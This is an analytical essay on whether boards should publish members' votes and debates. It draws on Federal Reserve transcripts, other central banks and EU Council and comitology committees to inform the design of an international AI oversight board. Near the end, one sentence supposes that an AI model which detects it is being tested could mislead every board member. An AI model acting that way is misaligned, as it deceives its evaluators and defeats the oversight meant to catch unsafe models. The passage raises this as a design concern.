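Economists have studied disclosure more closely on rate-setting committees than on any other kind of board. Several times a year, these committees face almost the same question of whether to raise, cut or hold an interest rate. Most members are specialists who work from the same staff forecasts, and anyone can later look up what happened to inflation and unemployment. The US Federal Reserve also has word-for-word transcripts of its debates, some from years when the speakers thought no outsider would ever read them.

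The Fed sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which has nineteen participants. Seven are governors, nominated by the US president and confirmed by the Senate. The other twelve are presidents of regional Reserve Banks, chosen by those banks' boards. Twelve people vote at any one meeting: the governors, the New York president, and four of the other presidents in rotation. The rest still attend and recommend a rate. The FOMC is a useful comparison for designing an AI board because the regional presidents have ties to a particular place, as national members would.

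### The tapes of 1993

The FOMC had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had typed up the recordings first and kept the transcripts. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reports that one governor and one regional president had found this out a few months earlier, and that another president later testified to having known since 1989. The other members had thought they were speaking in private. In November the committee agreed to publish past transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1994 it extended the rule to future meetings.

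Greenspan warned the House Banking Committee that members of the Federal Open Market Committee could not raise half-formed ideas if the public would soon read them, and that the record of their meetings would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The Fed published votes by name both before and after 1993, so the episode tests what happens when a board that already has recorded votes also publishes its debate. It provides very little evidence on whether the votes themselves should be secret.

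### Less disagreement in the room

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first study to use the episode. It covers the meetings from 1989 to 1997, all chaired by Greenspan, who in those years stated his proposal first and then asked the others for their views. Meade and Stasavage could therefore code each reply as agreement or disagreement with him. They found that members were less likely to disagree aloud after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. The same test on formal votes showed no effect. In the 2004 version of the paper, they reported that the change appeared in opinions on both the current rate and the "bias", the committee's hint about its next move.

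The raw counts are less tidy. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, used the same data, left out 1993, and compared the 32 meetings before it with the 32 after. These are their figures for voting members, with the regional presidents' numbers worked out by subtraction:

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions given | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with the chair | 48 | 27 |
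| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
| – by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Votes against the chair's proposal | 35 | 13 |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 |
| – by regional presidents | 19 | 11 |
| Spoke against the proposal, then voted for it | 27 | 16 |

Votes against the proposal fell by 63%, more than the 44% fall in spoken disagreement. So the finding that votes did not change depends either on how Meade and Stasavage adjusted for the economy or on there being too few dissenting votes to detect a change. This is a real weakness, because the votes were public all along and the transcripts should not have affected them. If something else, such as Greenspan's growing authority, cut the votes against him by more than half, it could also have cut spoken disagreement.

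Swank and colleagues considered whether monetary policy had become less controversial. They doubt it because, by their count, the committee changed its rate ten times in the later period and only five times in the earlier one. Seven of the ten changes were increases, some of them unpopular with the Clinton administration.

Of the members who objected aloud, 56% (27 of 48) then voted with Greenspan in the early period and 59% (16 of 27) in the later one. The transcripts seem to have led fewer members to object, without making those who still objected more likely to vote against him.

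### Where the debate went

Greenspan also predicted that members would start settling matters one to one before the meeting and use the meeting to announce what they had agreed. Swank and colleagues developed this prediction into a model in which a committee of two governors and one regional president decides whether to change a rate. As in Visser and Swank's model, members want to appear united. If a transcript will expose their disagreements, they have a reason to settle them in a "pre-meeting" without cameras or minutes.

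If all three members attend, the transcript shows them agreeing, and the public learns no more than from a closed meeting. If only the two governors attend, the public learns a little more because it can compare their joint position with the president's. But the decision may be worse, because the governors settled their position before hearing the president's opinion.

Laurence Meyer, a Federal Reserve governor from 1996 to 2002, described something similar in a memoir that Swank and colleagues quote. Greenspan at first visited the governors individually before FOMC meetings to secure their votes. Later he used the Board's meeting the day before instead. Meyer found the discussion there a much more genuine exchange than the prepared speeches at the FOMC meeting. The regional presidents took part in neither the visits nor the Board meetings.

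The counts are consistent with this account. Spoken disagreement fell by 71% among governors, who had a private meeting, and by 29% among the presidents, who did not. But Meyer joined the Board three years after the tapes became known, so his memoir can't show that their disclosure caused the private talks to begin. There is another possible reason for the talks, because a chair who likes unanimity has reason to count votes in advance under any disclosure rule.

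The worry for an AI board is that private talks would exclude some members. If the members from the two or three countries with leading AI companies met the evening before a board meeting, the other eight or nine would be left to read prepared statements there, yet the record would look fully open.

### More preparation and more conformity

Simply comparing the years before and after 1993 cannot isolate the effect of publicity, because the economy also changed, and with it the topics of discussion. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) therefore compares newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members have more to prove, so publicity should affect them more, whereas a change in the economy should affect both groups alike.

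They measured speech by counting words and numbers and by using an algorithm that sorts vocabulary into topics and estimates how much time each speaker spends on each. Meetings as a whole became more scripted and more quantitative, and members interrupted one another less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (2015) describes a separate text study with a similar result. Most of the change in that study was in what members meant, and only some was in their choice of words.

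After the change, newcomers used more figures and covered a wider range of topics than veterans in the first half of the meeting, when members review the economy and can prepare beforehand. In the second half, when members debate what to do and have to improvise, newcomers interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publicity apparently made newcomers prepare more and take fewer risks in the meeting.

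To weigh the two effects against each other, Hansen and colleagues scored each member's influence using a method similar to PageRank, which Google devised to rank web pages. A member scores highly if other members, especially influential ones, later take up the same topics. Newcomers' scores rose after 1993, particularly for influence over what Greenspan talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

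This score does not show whether decisions improved, because a newcomer who reads out more regional data can change the topics under discussion without improving the decision. Less debate is also a loss, because members learn from one another during a meeting, as Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran (2025) found from the transcripts in *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes*. They can hardly do so if everybody reads from a script.

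In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to review its transparency practices. On his advice, it keeps the early, exploratory discussion private and, after eight years, publishes a transcript of the final meeting, where members explain their votes. This is a sensible division. An AI board could likewise publish a transcript of the meeting that members prepare for, while keeping earlier discussion private so that they can think aloud.

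### Did the advice get better?

Iaryczower and colleagues asked whether members gave more accurate advice once they knew outsiders would read it. They coded 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. In debate, 22% of the recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents.

No record shows the correct interest rate for a meeting in 1974, so the researchers inferred it from a model. In the model, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for higher rates, or in a recession, which calls for lower ones. Some members, about half by the researchers' estimate, are experts who always know which it is. The others see an imperfect signal, may lean towards high or low rates, and want outsiders to think they are experts. The researchers estimated the probable state of the economy from staff forecasts and the pattern of members'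 recommendations, and counted a recommendation as correct if it matched that state.

Outsiders in the model never learn the truth, and they judge each member partly by what the others recommended. They see only the committee's decision under secrecy, but every recommendation under transparency.

Under these assumptions, members were more likely to be right under transparency throughout the period. The gain looks modest. Iaryczower and colleagues give no single figure, but they plot both rules on a scale from about 80% to 95%, so the difference is less than 15 percentage points and probably much less. They call the overall effect of career concerns on accuracy "moderately positive". Transparency did better than secrecy in recessions but worse in booms, so someone who feared inflation far more than unemployment could reasonably prefer secrecy.

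Accuracy rose mainly because members hid their leanings. Those who usually wanted high rates voted for lower ones, and those who usually wanted low rates voted for higher ones, to look like real experts, who would lean neither way. This effect outweighed the distortions that earlier writers had worried about, including conformity. The students Mattozzi and Nakaguma studied in Bologna behaved similarly when their votes were public and their biases were strong.

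This is the best evidence that publishing debate can help, but it leaves out some of the most likely problems. The model scores individual recommendations and assumes that members form them without hearing one another, but Greenspan spoke first for much of the period, and the governors had met the day before. On the example board, suppose publicity raises each member's accuracy from 70% to 75% but leads five members to copy the chair. The board's accuracy then falls from 92% to 75%, because the chair and those five members form a majority that always votes together.

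Another weakness of the scoring is that it tends to count members as right when the whole committee and its staff misread the economy together. In the model, outsiders before 1993 also see only the decision, although in fact they could see the votes. Iaryczower and colleagues tested this simplification in an appendix by adding public votes and a personal penalty for dissenting. That version correctly predicted 76% of the votes, and they concluded that the simplification had not seriously biased their results.

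### The pull of the home district

Publication had a less welcome effect on the regional presidents. While they thought the debate was private, unemployment in their districts made almost no difference to how often they disagreed with the chair. Once they expected publication, each extra percentage point of local unemployment, relative to the national rate, cut the chance of disagreement by about five percentage points. The presidents usually wanted higher interest rates than the chair, so those from districts with higher unemployment moved towards his position.

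Iaryczower and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with the median president. As local unemployment rises from 3 points below the national rate to 3.35 points above it, this president's recommended rate goes from 0.14 percentage points above the adopted rate to 0.14 below it. That difference of 0.28 points is roughly one of the Fed's usual 0.25-point steps.

A president who speaks up for a depressed district may be offering useful local knowledge, which is not in itself evidence of posturing. It is more worrying that when Iaryczower and colleagues made regional differences 50% larger in their simulations, members made more errors under transparency, while nothing changed under secrecy. In simulated committees of seven governors or seven presidents, the governors gave more accurate advice under both rules, and transparency widened the gap.

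An AI board with one member from each of eleven countries would be much more like the committee of presidents. The overall finding in favour of transparency comes from a committee in which governors, who have no district of their own, hold seven of the twelve votes, so it may not apply to a board without such members.

### What recorded votes leave out

The gap between 22% and 7% shows that recorded votes can make a committee look far more united than it is. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) traces most of the Fed's hidden disagreement to different beliefs about how the economy works, and much less of it to different forecasts. Members of an AI board would probably differ in the same way. They might accept the same test results but disagree about whether a model that behaves well in testing will behave well in use.

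Members who disagree with a decision may still vote for it to protect their influence. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) found that dissenters lose much of their ability to influence policy at later meetings, which helps the chair keep dissent low. This penalty comes from others at the meeting, who know how each member voted, so leaving names out of the published record would not remove it. A secret ballot would hide votes from colleagues too, but would help only members who had not already objected aloud.

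The Fed's anonymous rate projections reveal some of the disagreement missing from its recorded votes. Four times a year, each participant submits a projection of where rates should go, and the Fed publishes the projections without names. In December 2025, two voters dissented by name because they opposed a cut, but according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Fed's Silent Dissenters* (2025), six of the projections implied no cut. Non-voting presidents also submit projections, so the other four may have come from them. An AI board could easily do the same by publishing its members' risk estimates without names alongside their named votes. A wide gap between the two would suggest that members were voting against their own judgment.

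### Four ways to publish a vote

| Central bank | Votes | Record of the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Named | Minutes without names after three weeks, transcript after five years |
| Bank of England | Named, with each member's reasons | Minutes with the decision, partial transcript after eight years |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | Count without names | Minutes without names after two weeks |
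| European Central Bank | Not published | Account without names after about four weeks, full minutes after 30 years |

The Fed and the Bank of England both name their voters, but members of the British committee in its early years were about twice as likely to dissent as the Fed's. In August 2005 the Bank's governor, Mervyn King, lost a five-to-four vote. A Fed chair who lost a vote would face talk of a crisis. Publishing names evidently does not determine how freely members dissent, and the chair's authority may matter more.

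In November 2025 the Bank of England began publishing a short statement from each member explaining his or her vote. At the Fed, members who dissent can publish their own. The president of the Minneapolis Fed did so after voting against the majority in July 2026. His *Statement on My FOMC Dissent* (Kashkari, 2026) explains that he wanted to raise interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point because inflation had exceeded its target for more than five years.

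Australia chose a compromise between secret and recorded votes by publishing the count without names. Its central bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Board, set up in 2025, reported in July of that year that it had voted six to three to hold interest rates, so markets could see that the decision was fairly close. One of the nine is the head of the Australian Treasury, who can vote without publicly siding with or against the government's wishes. However, nobody outside the board can check whether the official ever departs from those wishes. An AI board that included serving civil servants would face the same trade-off.

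Kevin Warsh, whose review shaped the Bank of England's transcripts, became chair of the Fed in 2026. He had said at his confirmation hearing that he wanted "messier" meetings (Metals Mine, *Kevin Warsh says he wants 'messier' Fed meetings*). That spring, three regional presidents had dissented over a phrase in the committee's statement that hinted at future cuts. At Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June, the statement shrank to 132 words from 341 in April and gave no hint of the next move (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). A shorter statement gives members less to dissent from in public, though they can still argue freely in private.

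The Fed will also vote less often, holding seven rate-setting meetings in 2027 and six in 2028, down from eight, and using the others to discuss strategy (Gerlach, *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, 2026). *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms the 2027 cut, citing the Fed's calendar. By 2028, outsiders will have a quarter fewer recorded votes a year from each voter to judge.

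### Buiter, Issing and the national governors

The European Central Bank is the closest of the four to an international AI board, because most members of its Governing Council are the heads of national central banks. Its statute makes the proceedings confidential and lets the Council decide whether to publish the outcome. In 1999, the euro's first year, two economists debated whether this was wise in the *Journal of Common Market Studies*.

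Willem Buiter, then a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, attacked the European Central Bank's secrecy in an article called *Alice in Euroland*. He wanted the ECB to publish its minutes and its members' individual votes, because he thought such an independent institution owed the public an account of how each member used that independence. Otmar Issing, the ECB's chief economist, replied that the Governing Council answered for its decisions as a body. He argued that publishing votes would encourage people to see the governors as national representatives and expose them to pressure from home, when their duty was to the euro area as a whole.

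Issing's argument holds only if votes stay secret from the people who would apply the pressure. If a finance minister can find out how a governor voted by asking the governor or a colleague, the pressure remains and secrecy hides it from the public. The rule also doesn't stop members from making their disagreement public. In September 2019 Klaas Knot, the head of the Dutch central bank, publicly criticised a package of measures the day after the Council had adopted it.

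On the other hand, a private question from a minister puts much less pressure on a governor than a headline does, because the governor can give the minister a vague answer. A headline brings pressure from voters, newspapers and opposition parties at once. In the Fed's case, the home audience seemed to matter more once the record was open.

Later research has mostly found that conditions at home influence board members whether or not their votes are public. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2013), Hayo and Méon calculated the interest rate that each member of the European Central Bank's Governing Council would have wanted if members cared about the whole euro area, and if they cared about their own countries. They combined these rates under different decision rules and compared the results with the rates the bank actually set. The best match came from assuming that members pursued national aims and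 bargained, with larger economies carrying more weight. This evidence is indirect, since nobody outside could see the votes, but it suggests that secrecy did not lead members to put the euro area ahead of their own countries.

The American evidence comes from a system of recorded votes. *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?* (Fos and Xu, 2025) uses the rotation of votes among the regional presidents to identify meetings at which economic conditions in the voting districts affected the Fed's rate but conditions in the non-voting districts did not. All the presidents attend and speak, so the difference must come largely from the right to vote. The effect remained after controlling for national conditions and the staff's forecasts.

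This evidence does not strongly support either side of the 1999 argument. National interests still influenced the European Central Bank despite its secret votes, as regional interests did the Federal Reserve despite its public ones. The 1993 episode gives Issing's fear some support, because it is the one case in which researchers can compare the same institution before and after a change. But that change made members' remarks public, and the presidents' votes were already public. A stronger test would need a board of national members that started or stopped publishing how each member voted.

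### From interest rates to AI models

Some of these findings should apply fairly well to AI boards. Their members would also be specialists with reputations to protect, would read the same file, and would often hear the chair's view before giving their own. They would have the same reasons to prepare harder, object less and talk before meetings. The five-year delay in the Fed's rule outlasts most technical secrets in AI, yet it was too short to stop members from changing how they spoke. So a delay that protects a company's information may do little to help a member who expects a long career speak freely.

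The estimates of accuracy from central banks apply less well to AI boards. A central bank that sets the wrong rate can usually correct it at the next meeting, and inflation figures arrive every month. An AI board might approve models for years before one caused serious harm.

An AI oversight board would learn very slowly from its own record whether secret or recorded votes led to fewer incidents. Suppose 5% of approved models cause a serious incident when votes are secret and 2.5% do when votes are recorded. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 900 approvals under each rule. A board that approved forty models a year would need about 45 years to reach that number under both rules. The models, and probably the board, would have changed greatly long before then.

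The method of Iaryczower and colleagues might offer a way around this, because it infers who was right from the pattern of recommendations rather than from outcomes. A board could try it if it kept a confidential record of what each member recommended before the vote. But the method works only if members' mistakes are largely independent, given the true state. On an AI board, all eleven members might rely on the same test, and a model that detected the test might mislead them all. The method would then rate the board as very accurate even though every member was wrong.

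## Boards of government delegates: evidence from the EU Council and its committees

Government delegates vote on instructions from a ministry at home, unlike central bank rate-setters, who are expected to vote as they see fit. The ministry already knows how its delegate will vote, so withholding names hides the vote only from the public and from other governments. The delegate's own view of the evidence may not matter at all. If eleven governments each instruct a delegate, the calculations for eleven independent judges apply only to the extent that the governments judge independently of one another.

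The European Union is the best place to study government delegates, because the same governments vote there under two disclosure rules. When ministers vote on laws in the Council of the European Union, the Council publishes each country's vote. When officials from the same governments vote on detailed measures in comitology committees, the EU publishes the result but usually not who voted which way. The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of disclosure, because the committees also handle different subjects, and someone else can decide for them when they fail to agree.

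### How ministers vote on laws

The Council passes most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament, on proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Most laws need a qualified majority. *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union* (Novak, 2014) explains that since November 2014 this has meant at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. With 27 states, 55% means 15. An abstention has the same effect as a no, because the required share is of all the states, not just those that vote.

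The Council has published its votes since 1993, a reform that followed Danish voters' rejection of the Maastricht Treaty in a referendum. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, ministers have also had to meet in public when they debate or vote on a draft law, and the Council posts the video. The government holding the rotating presidency tells the ministers when the cameras go on and off, and they stay in the same seats throughout.

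By the time the ministers meet, they usually have little left to settle. Ambassadors have already done most of the bargaining in the Committee of Permanent Representatives, which meets in private and never takes a formal vote.

### Ministers who lose quietly

About 80% of the EU Council laws that needed only a qualified majority have passed without opposition. In *The Opacity of Consensus*, Novak (2011) investigated why through 45 interviews with Council participants between 2006 and 2008. They told her that the presidency wants to pass as many laws as it can, so it makes concessions only until it has a qualified majority, rather than seeking unanimity. Governments that are still unhappy see that they have lost, and most of them vote yes.

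Ministers avoid voting no largely because of who will see the vote. Journalists and opposition parties at home tend to treat a no vote as a failed negotiation, so a minister who casts one makes a defeat public. The same minister may later have to steer the law through the national parliament, which is awkward if they opposed it in Brussels. Some governments explicitly told their delegations to keep quiet about defeats. A no vote also irritates the presidency and the Commission, whose help the minister will want in later negotiations.

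On the example board, members who privately split six to five could therefore vote eleven to zero on the record. The auditor could then no longer use voting records to test for capture, since every member's record would look the same.

Interviews are good evidence of the motives people will admit to, but they cannot show how many yes votes came from defeated ministers. Novak found that losing ministers already kept quiet in the late 1980s, before the Council published any votes, so publication did not create the habit. Her interviewees thought that publication now reinforces it, and an official in the Council's secretariat told her that broadcasting the sessions deters losers from voting no. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on the participants' own explanations of their behaviour.

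After the Council opened some of its sessions to the public, ministers moved the real bargaining to lunch, much as Greenspan's governors settled things before the meeting. In the Environment Council, some presidencies deliberately brought disputes into the open, because ministers found it hard to oppose environmental protection on camera. Several negotiators credited this tactic with getting laws passed. Novak adds that nobody can be sure these reluctant governments will apply the laws properly. If an AI board debated a feared model in public, its members might likewise find it easy to vote for a halt and then do little to enforce it.

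Published votes do let journalists catch one kind of dishonesty. Novak heard of ministers who announced at home that they had voted against a law they had supported. Journalists could not check that claim if the ballot were secret.

Disclosure rules do not affect the informal privileges of large states. According to Novak, a Council presidency will not outvote a large country, even when it has enough votes to do so. An AI board that followed the same custom for the United States or China would give them an unwritten veto, and its published votes would show only agreement.

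### Playing to voters

The usual worry about open negotiations is that they encourage national posturing, which seems to conflict with ministers hiding their defeats. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used game theory to model bargaining in public and behind closed doors, and concluded that governments take uncompromising positions more often when outsiders can watch.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Voters think there is an 80% chance that their delegate is loyal to them and a 20% chance that the delegate mainly wants to please foreign colleagues. They cannot tell a good compromise from a bad one. A loyal delegate accepts only the good ones, which are half of those on offer, while a disloyal delegate accepts them all. If voters see the delegate accept a compromise, the probability of loyalty falls from 80% to 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6). If they see a refusal, it rises to 100%.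 Even a loyal delegate therefore has a reason to refuse a good compromise. Behind closed doors, refusing would not make voters trust the delegate more, because they would not see it. The drawback of secrecy is that it also protects disloyal delegates.

Evidence on opening positions in the Council fits the model. Cross (2013), in *Striking a pose*, found that negotiators tend to start from more extreme positions when they know outsiders can observe them. This is consistent with Novak's silent ministers because the two behaviours occur at different stages. A minister can take a tough position at the start to impress people at home, then vote yes at the end because a no would only confirm that they had lost.

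Governments sometimes benefit from opposing a law through to the final vote. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2016), in *Government Responsiveness in the European Union*, studied government votes in the Council between January 1999 and October 2011. They counted a no or an abstention as opposition, and compared it with what each country's citizens had thought of EU membership six months earlier. They concentrated on subjects where a new law was likely to extend the EU's powers, and left out agriculture, economic affairs and the internal market, where those powers were already well established. Governments opposed such laws more often when their citizens were sceptical of the EU, and the link was stronger when parties at home had begun to talk more about Europe. The link held after allowing for unemployment, payments from the EU budget and the governing parties' own positions.

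The effect is small in absolute terms. Governments opposed a law in only 1.33% of the votes in the sample. When Europe was becoming a bigger issue at home, a typical swing in opinion moved that rate by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, or roughly 8% to 23% of its usual level. Hagemann and colleagues call this signalling, because the law passes anyway and the government only shows voters where it stands. Such signalling does little harm to other governments in the Council, but it would do more on the example board, where one vote can change the result.

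Newspapers write more about laws that governments oppose. Across seven countries, a law that none of their governments opposed drew 0.4 articles on average, a law that two opposed drew one article, and a law that three opposed drew 1.4. Controversial laws attract both opposition and reporters, so the votes may not have caused the extra coverage. Even so, a minister can reasonably expect news of a no vote to reach some people at home, as it did in 2011 when Spain opposed higher road tolls for lorries.

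Recordings of 224 televised legislative debates between 2010 and 2016, containing 3,631 speeches by national representatives, show how ministers behaved before the vote. Ministers from pro-EU governments expressed more support for compromises when their citizens had a good image of the EU, and more often asked for delay when the image was poor. The speeches of Eurosceptic governments varied much less with public opinion. Ministers rarely gave voters' views as their reason, so the influence would be hard to spot in any single speech. All these debates were televised, so it is unknown what the same ministers would have said in private.

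National parliaments affect how governments oppose a law more than whether they oppose it. Van Gruisen and Crombez (2019), in *National parliamentary control and voting in the Council of the European Union*, examined 32,756 votes on 1,387 proposals between 2004 and 2014. Governments dissented in 3.5% of the votes. This figure is higher than Hagemann's partly because it includes yes votes with a critical statement attached. Governments under strong parliamentary control were no more likely to dissent, but when they did, they more often voted no instead of abstaining or adding a statement. Diplomats told Van Gruisen and Crombez that colleagues resent a no vote far more than an abstention.

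This control is tight in Denmark, where parliament gives ministers a mandate and a minister must vote no on any proposal that falls outside it, even when the proposal will pass anyway and a softer position would earn goodwill. In the terms used for AI boards, the Danish parliament is an effective principal, but it gives up some influence to hold its ministers accountable. It can easily check whether they obeyed because the vote is public.

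### How a committee can avoid deciding

EU laws leave many details to the Commission, such as whether to authorise a particular pesticide. National governments supervise the Commission through comitology committees. Each state has one official delegation, and a Commission official chairs without a vote. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets the procedure. For measures of general scope, and for those on health, safety or the environment, a committee normally uses the "examination procedure". The Commission sends the committee a draft, the members may suggest amendments, and the committee votes by the same qualified majority as the Council. If the draft fails, the Commission can take it to an appeal committee, also made up of government representatives, usually more senior ones.

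| Result of the vote | First committee | Appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | Commission must adopt the draft | Commission must adopt it |
| Qualified majority against | Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or appeal | Commission may not adopt it |
| Neither ("no opinion") | Commission may adopt it, with exceptions | Commission may adopt it |

After "no opinion" in the first committee, the Commission may not adopt a draft that concerns taxation, financial services or the health or safety of humans, animals or plants. It also may not adopt a draft if the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, or if a simple majority of the states (14 of 27) opposes the draft. In these cases, the Commission has to amend the draft or go to the appeal committee. If that committee also gives "no opinion", the Commission may adopt the draft, except for certain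 trade measures.

So a government can help block a qualified majority without voting against the draft, by abstaining or staying away from the meeting. But in a written vote, held by email, a government that does not reply by the deadline counts as agreeing.

The rule for emergencies also favours whoever acts first. Where the underlying law allows it, the Commission can put an urgent measure into force for up to six months before any vote. It must consult the committee within 14 days, and a qualified majority against the measure ends it at once. If the committee gives no opinion, the measure stays in force. An AI board could copy this rule for orders to cut off access to a model during an attack, but it would give a lot of power to the person who issues the order.

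The European Commission keeps a public register of committee proceedings, with agendas, summary records and voting results. For example, its *Overall voting result on a formal opinion* (2013) reports a vote on genetically modified maize with a ticked box beside "no opinion", on a form with fields for numbers of states. Under the committees' standard rules of procedure, the secretariat must leave individual positions out of the summary records. A member can ask for its position to be included in the minutes, but these go to the other members. For outsiders, this is close to an unattributed vote.

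### Glyphosate and modified crops

The system has struggled most with genetically modified crops. When the European Commission reviewed its decisions to authorise them, it found that no vote had ever produced a qualified majority for or against. Every vote therefore ended in "no opinion", and the appeal committee then repeated the result. In *Comitology*, a press release of February 2017, the Commission counted 17 acts on sensitive products, including modified crops and the weedkiller glyphosate, that it had to adopt in 2015 and 2016 without the governments taking a position. The Commission complained that it was deciding "without clear political backing".

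The glyphosate vote of June 2016 shows how governments can use abstention to avoid blame. The committee did not publish how each government voted, but the press soon reported it. Twenty governments voted to extend the approval, Malta voted against, and seven abstained, including Germany, France and Italy. The twenty represented little more than half the EU's population, well short of the 65% needed. EUbusiness reports that the appeal committee also failed to agree, and that the Commission then extended the approval for a limited period while the European Chemicals Agency finished its assessment. A government that had abstained could tell farmers that it had not voted for a ban and tell environmentalists that Brussels had approved the product.

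German governments usually abstain when the coalition parties disagree, so an abstention is not always an attempt to avoid blame. The parties disagreed about glyphosate, but in November 2017 the agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, broke with this custom and had Germany vote yes over the environment minister's objections. The appeal committee then approved a five-year renewal by 18 votes to 9, with one abstention, and Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked Schmidt. Germany's vote had been pivotal, and because it soon became public, Merkel had to answer for it. In 2023 Germany and France abstained again, the committees again reached no opinion, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

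Governments in the committees kept abstaining even though newspapers named them, so unpublished votes alone do not explain the abstentions. Reluctant governments could abstain because the Commission would decide if the committee did not. In the Council, ministers have no other body to decide for them, and governments on the losing side join the majority.

An AI board would have the same problem if it let its director decide whenever the members could not. Suppose the example board needs six votes to approve a model and six to refuse it. Four members abstain, and each of the other seven is right 70% of the time, independently. At least six of the seven would agree in only a third of cases (32.9% rightly and 0.4% wrongly), leaving the director to decide the other two-thirds. If the board instead decided by a majority of votes cast, the seven would always reach a decision and would be right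 87% of the time.

### The attempt to publish the votes

Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, complained about the glyphosate episode in his annual address in September 2016. In February 2017 the Commission proposed four changes, all to the appeal stage. It wanted to publish each government's vote in the appeal committee. It wanted to ignore abstentions and absences when calculating the majority, provided that at least half the states took part. It also wanted the power to call a second appeal meeting at ministerial level and to ask the Council for a non-binding opinion.

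In its proposal, the European Commission justified the second change by arguing that governments were not taking enough responsibility, because some abstained or did not turn up. Under the new count, the June 2016 vote would have been a clear approval instead of "no opinion", with 20 of the 21 voting states in favour, representing almost all of the 21 states' combined population. Publishing the names alone would have changed the "no opinion" result only if it had shamed some of the seven into choosing a side.

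Counting only the votes cast also has a drawback. The governments that abstained in June 2016 represented nearly half of the EU's population, and under this rule a yes from the other governments would have bound them too. The Commission would have had formal political backing, but without the support of three of the largest states.

The proposal never became law. A 2020 Council of the EU document sets out the amendments the European Parliament wanted, but the two institutions did not agree on a text, so the 2011 regulation still governs the committees. The governments whose votes the Commission wanted to publish had to approve the change through the Council. An AI board's founders should settle the disclosure rules before members take their seats, because delegates who are used to privacy have little reason to give it up.

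### What the courts will not let a committee hide

While the proposal stalled, campaigners and companies were using the courts to find out governments' positions. The EU's law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, lets people request any document that an EU institution holds. While a decision is pending, the institution can refuse if release would seriously undermine its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest favours release. After the decision, it can still withhold some internal opinions on similar conditions.

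In 2008, the campaign group Access Info Europe asked the Council for a note on a planned revision of the EU's law on public access to documents. The Council released the text but removed the names of the governments behind each suggested amendment. It argued that governments would find it harder to change their minds if they were named. Otmar Issing made the same argument for the European Central Bank's secrecy. In October 2013, the Court of Justice upheld a ruling against the Council in *Council v Access Info Europe* (C-280/11 P), because the Council had not shown that naming governments would do real harm.

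The General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, later rejected a blanket rule of secrecy for unfinished compromises. *De Capitani v European Parliament* (T-540/15), decided in March 2018, concerned "trilogues", the private talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the text of a law. Emilio De Capitani had asked for the column of a working table that showed the provisional deals. The court held that the Parliament could not presume such material confidential and, to refuse access, had to explain what harm release would do in the particular case.

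Both cases were about lawmaking, where the treaties require unusual openness. A committee that votes on a pesticide measure does not make laws in that sense, and the Commission argued that the committee's members needed more privacy. Pollinis, a French group that campaigns for bees, had asked for governments' positions on 2013 guidance for testing the risk pesticides pose to bees, which the committee had left unapproved for years. The Commission refused, citing the committees' rules of procedure, which make their discussions confidential. The General Court annulled the refusals in September 2022.

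The Commission appealed. In June 2024 Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that it dismiss the appeal. As Agence Europe reports, he agreed with the lower court that the decision-making was no longer under way, so the protection for pending decisions did not apply. The Commission lost the appeal on 16 January 2025 (C-726/22 P; Court of Justice of the EU, *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)*, 2025).

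The Commission lost again a year later. The law firm Covington & Burling had asked to see the positions of 22 governments on rules for certain plant substances in food, and the Commission had refused. The General Court annulled that refusal in June 2023, according to Agence Europe (2023). Agence Europe's *European Commission should have made public positions taken by Member States* reports that the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal on 5 February 2026 (C-540/23 P). A company's lawyers had used a transparency law to find out which governments had taken which side on a product rule, and a developer whose model an AI board had halted would want the same information about that board's decision.

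These rulings make a promise of secrecy hard to keep if it rests only on a committee's own rules of procedure. Regulation 182/2011 applies the Commission's access rules to the committees, and a committee's own rules cannot override that regulation. The promise is hardest to keep once the decision is final. Under EU law, "the votes shall be confidential" may in practice mean that the votes are released later, when an outsider requests them.

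The EU's access law covers documents that an EU institution has received as well as those it has written. An international AI board would not come under this law merely because European states belonged to it, but if the Commission attended as an observer and took home a list of votes, someone could ask the Commission for the list. National freedom-of-information laws could raise the same problem for copies held by national governments. Drafters who want lasting secrecy should therefore provide for it in the founding treaty and limit who receives copies of voting records.

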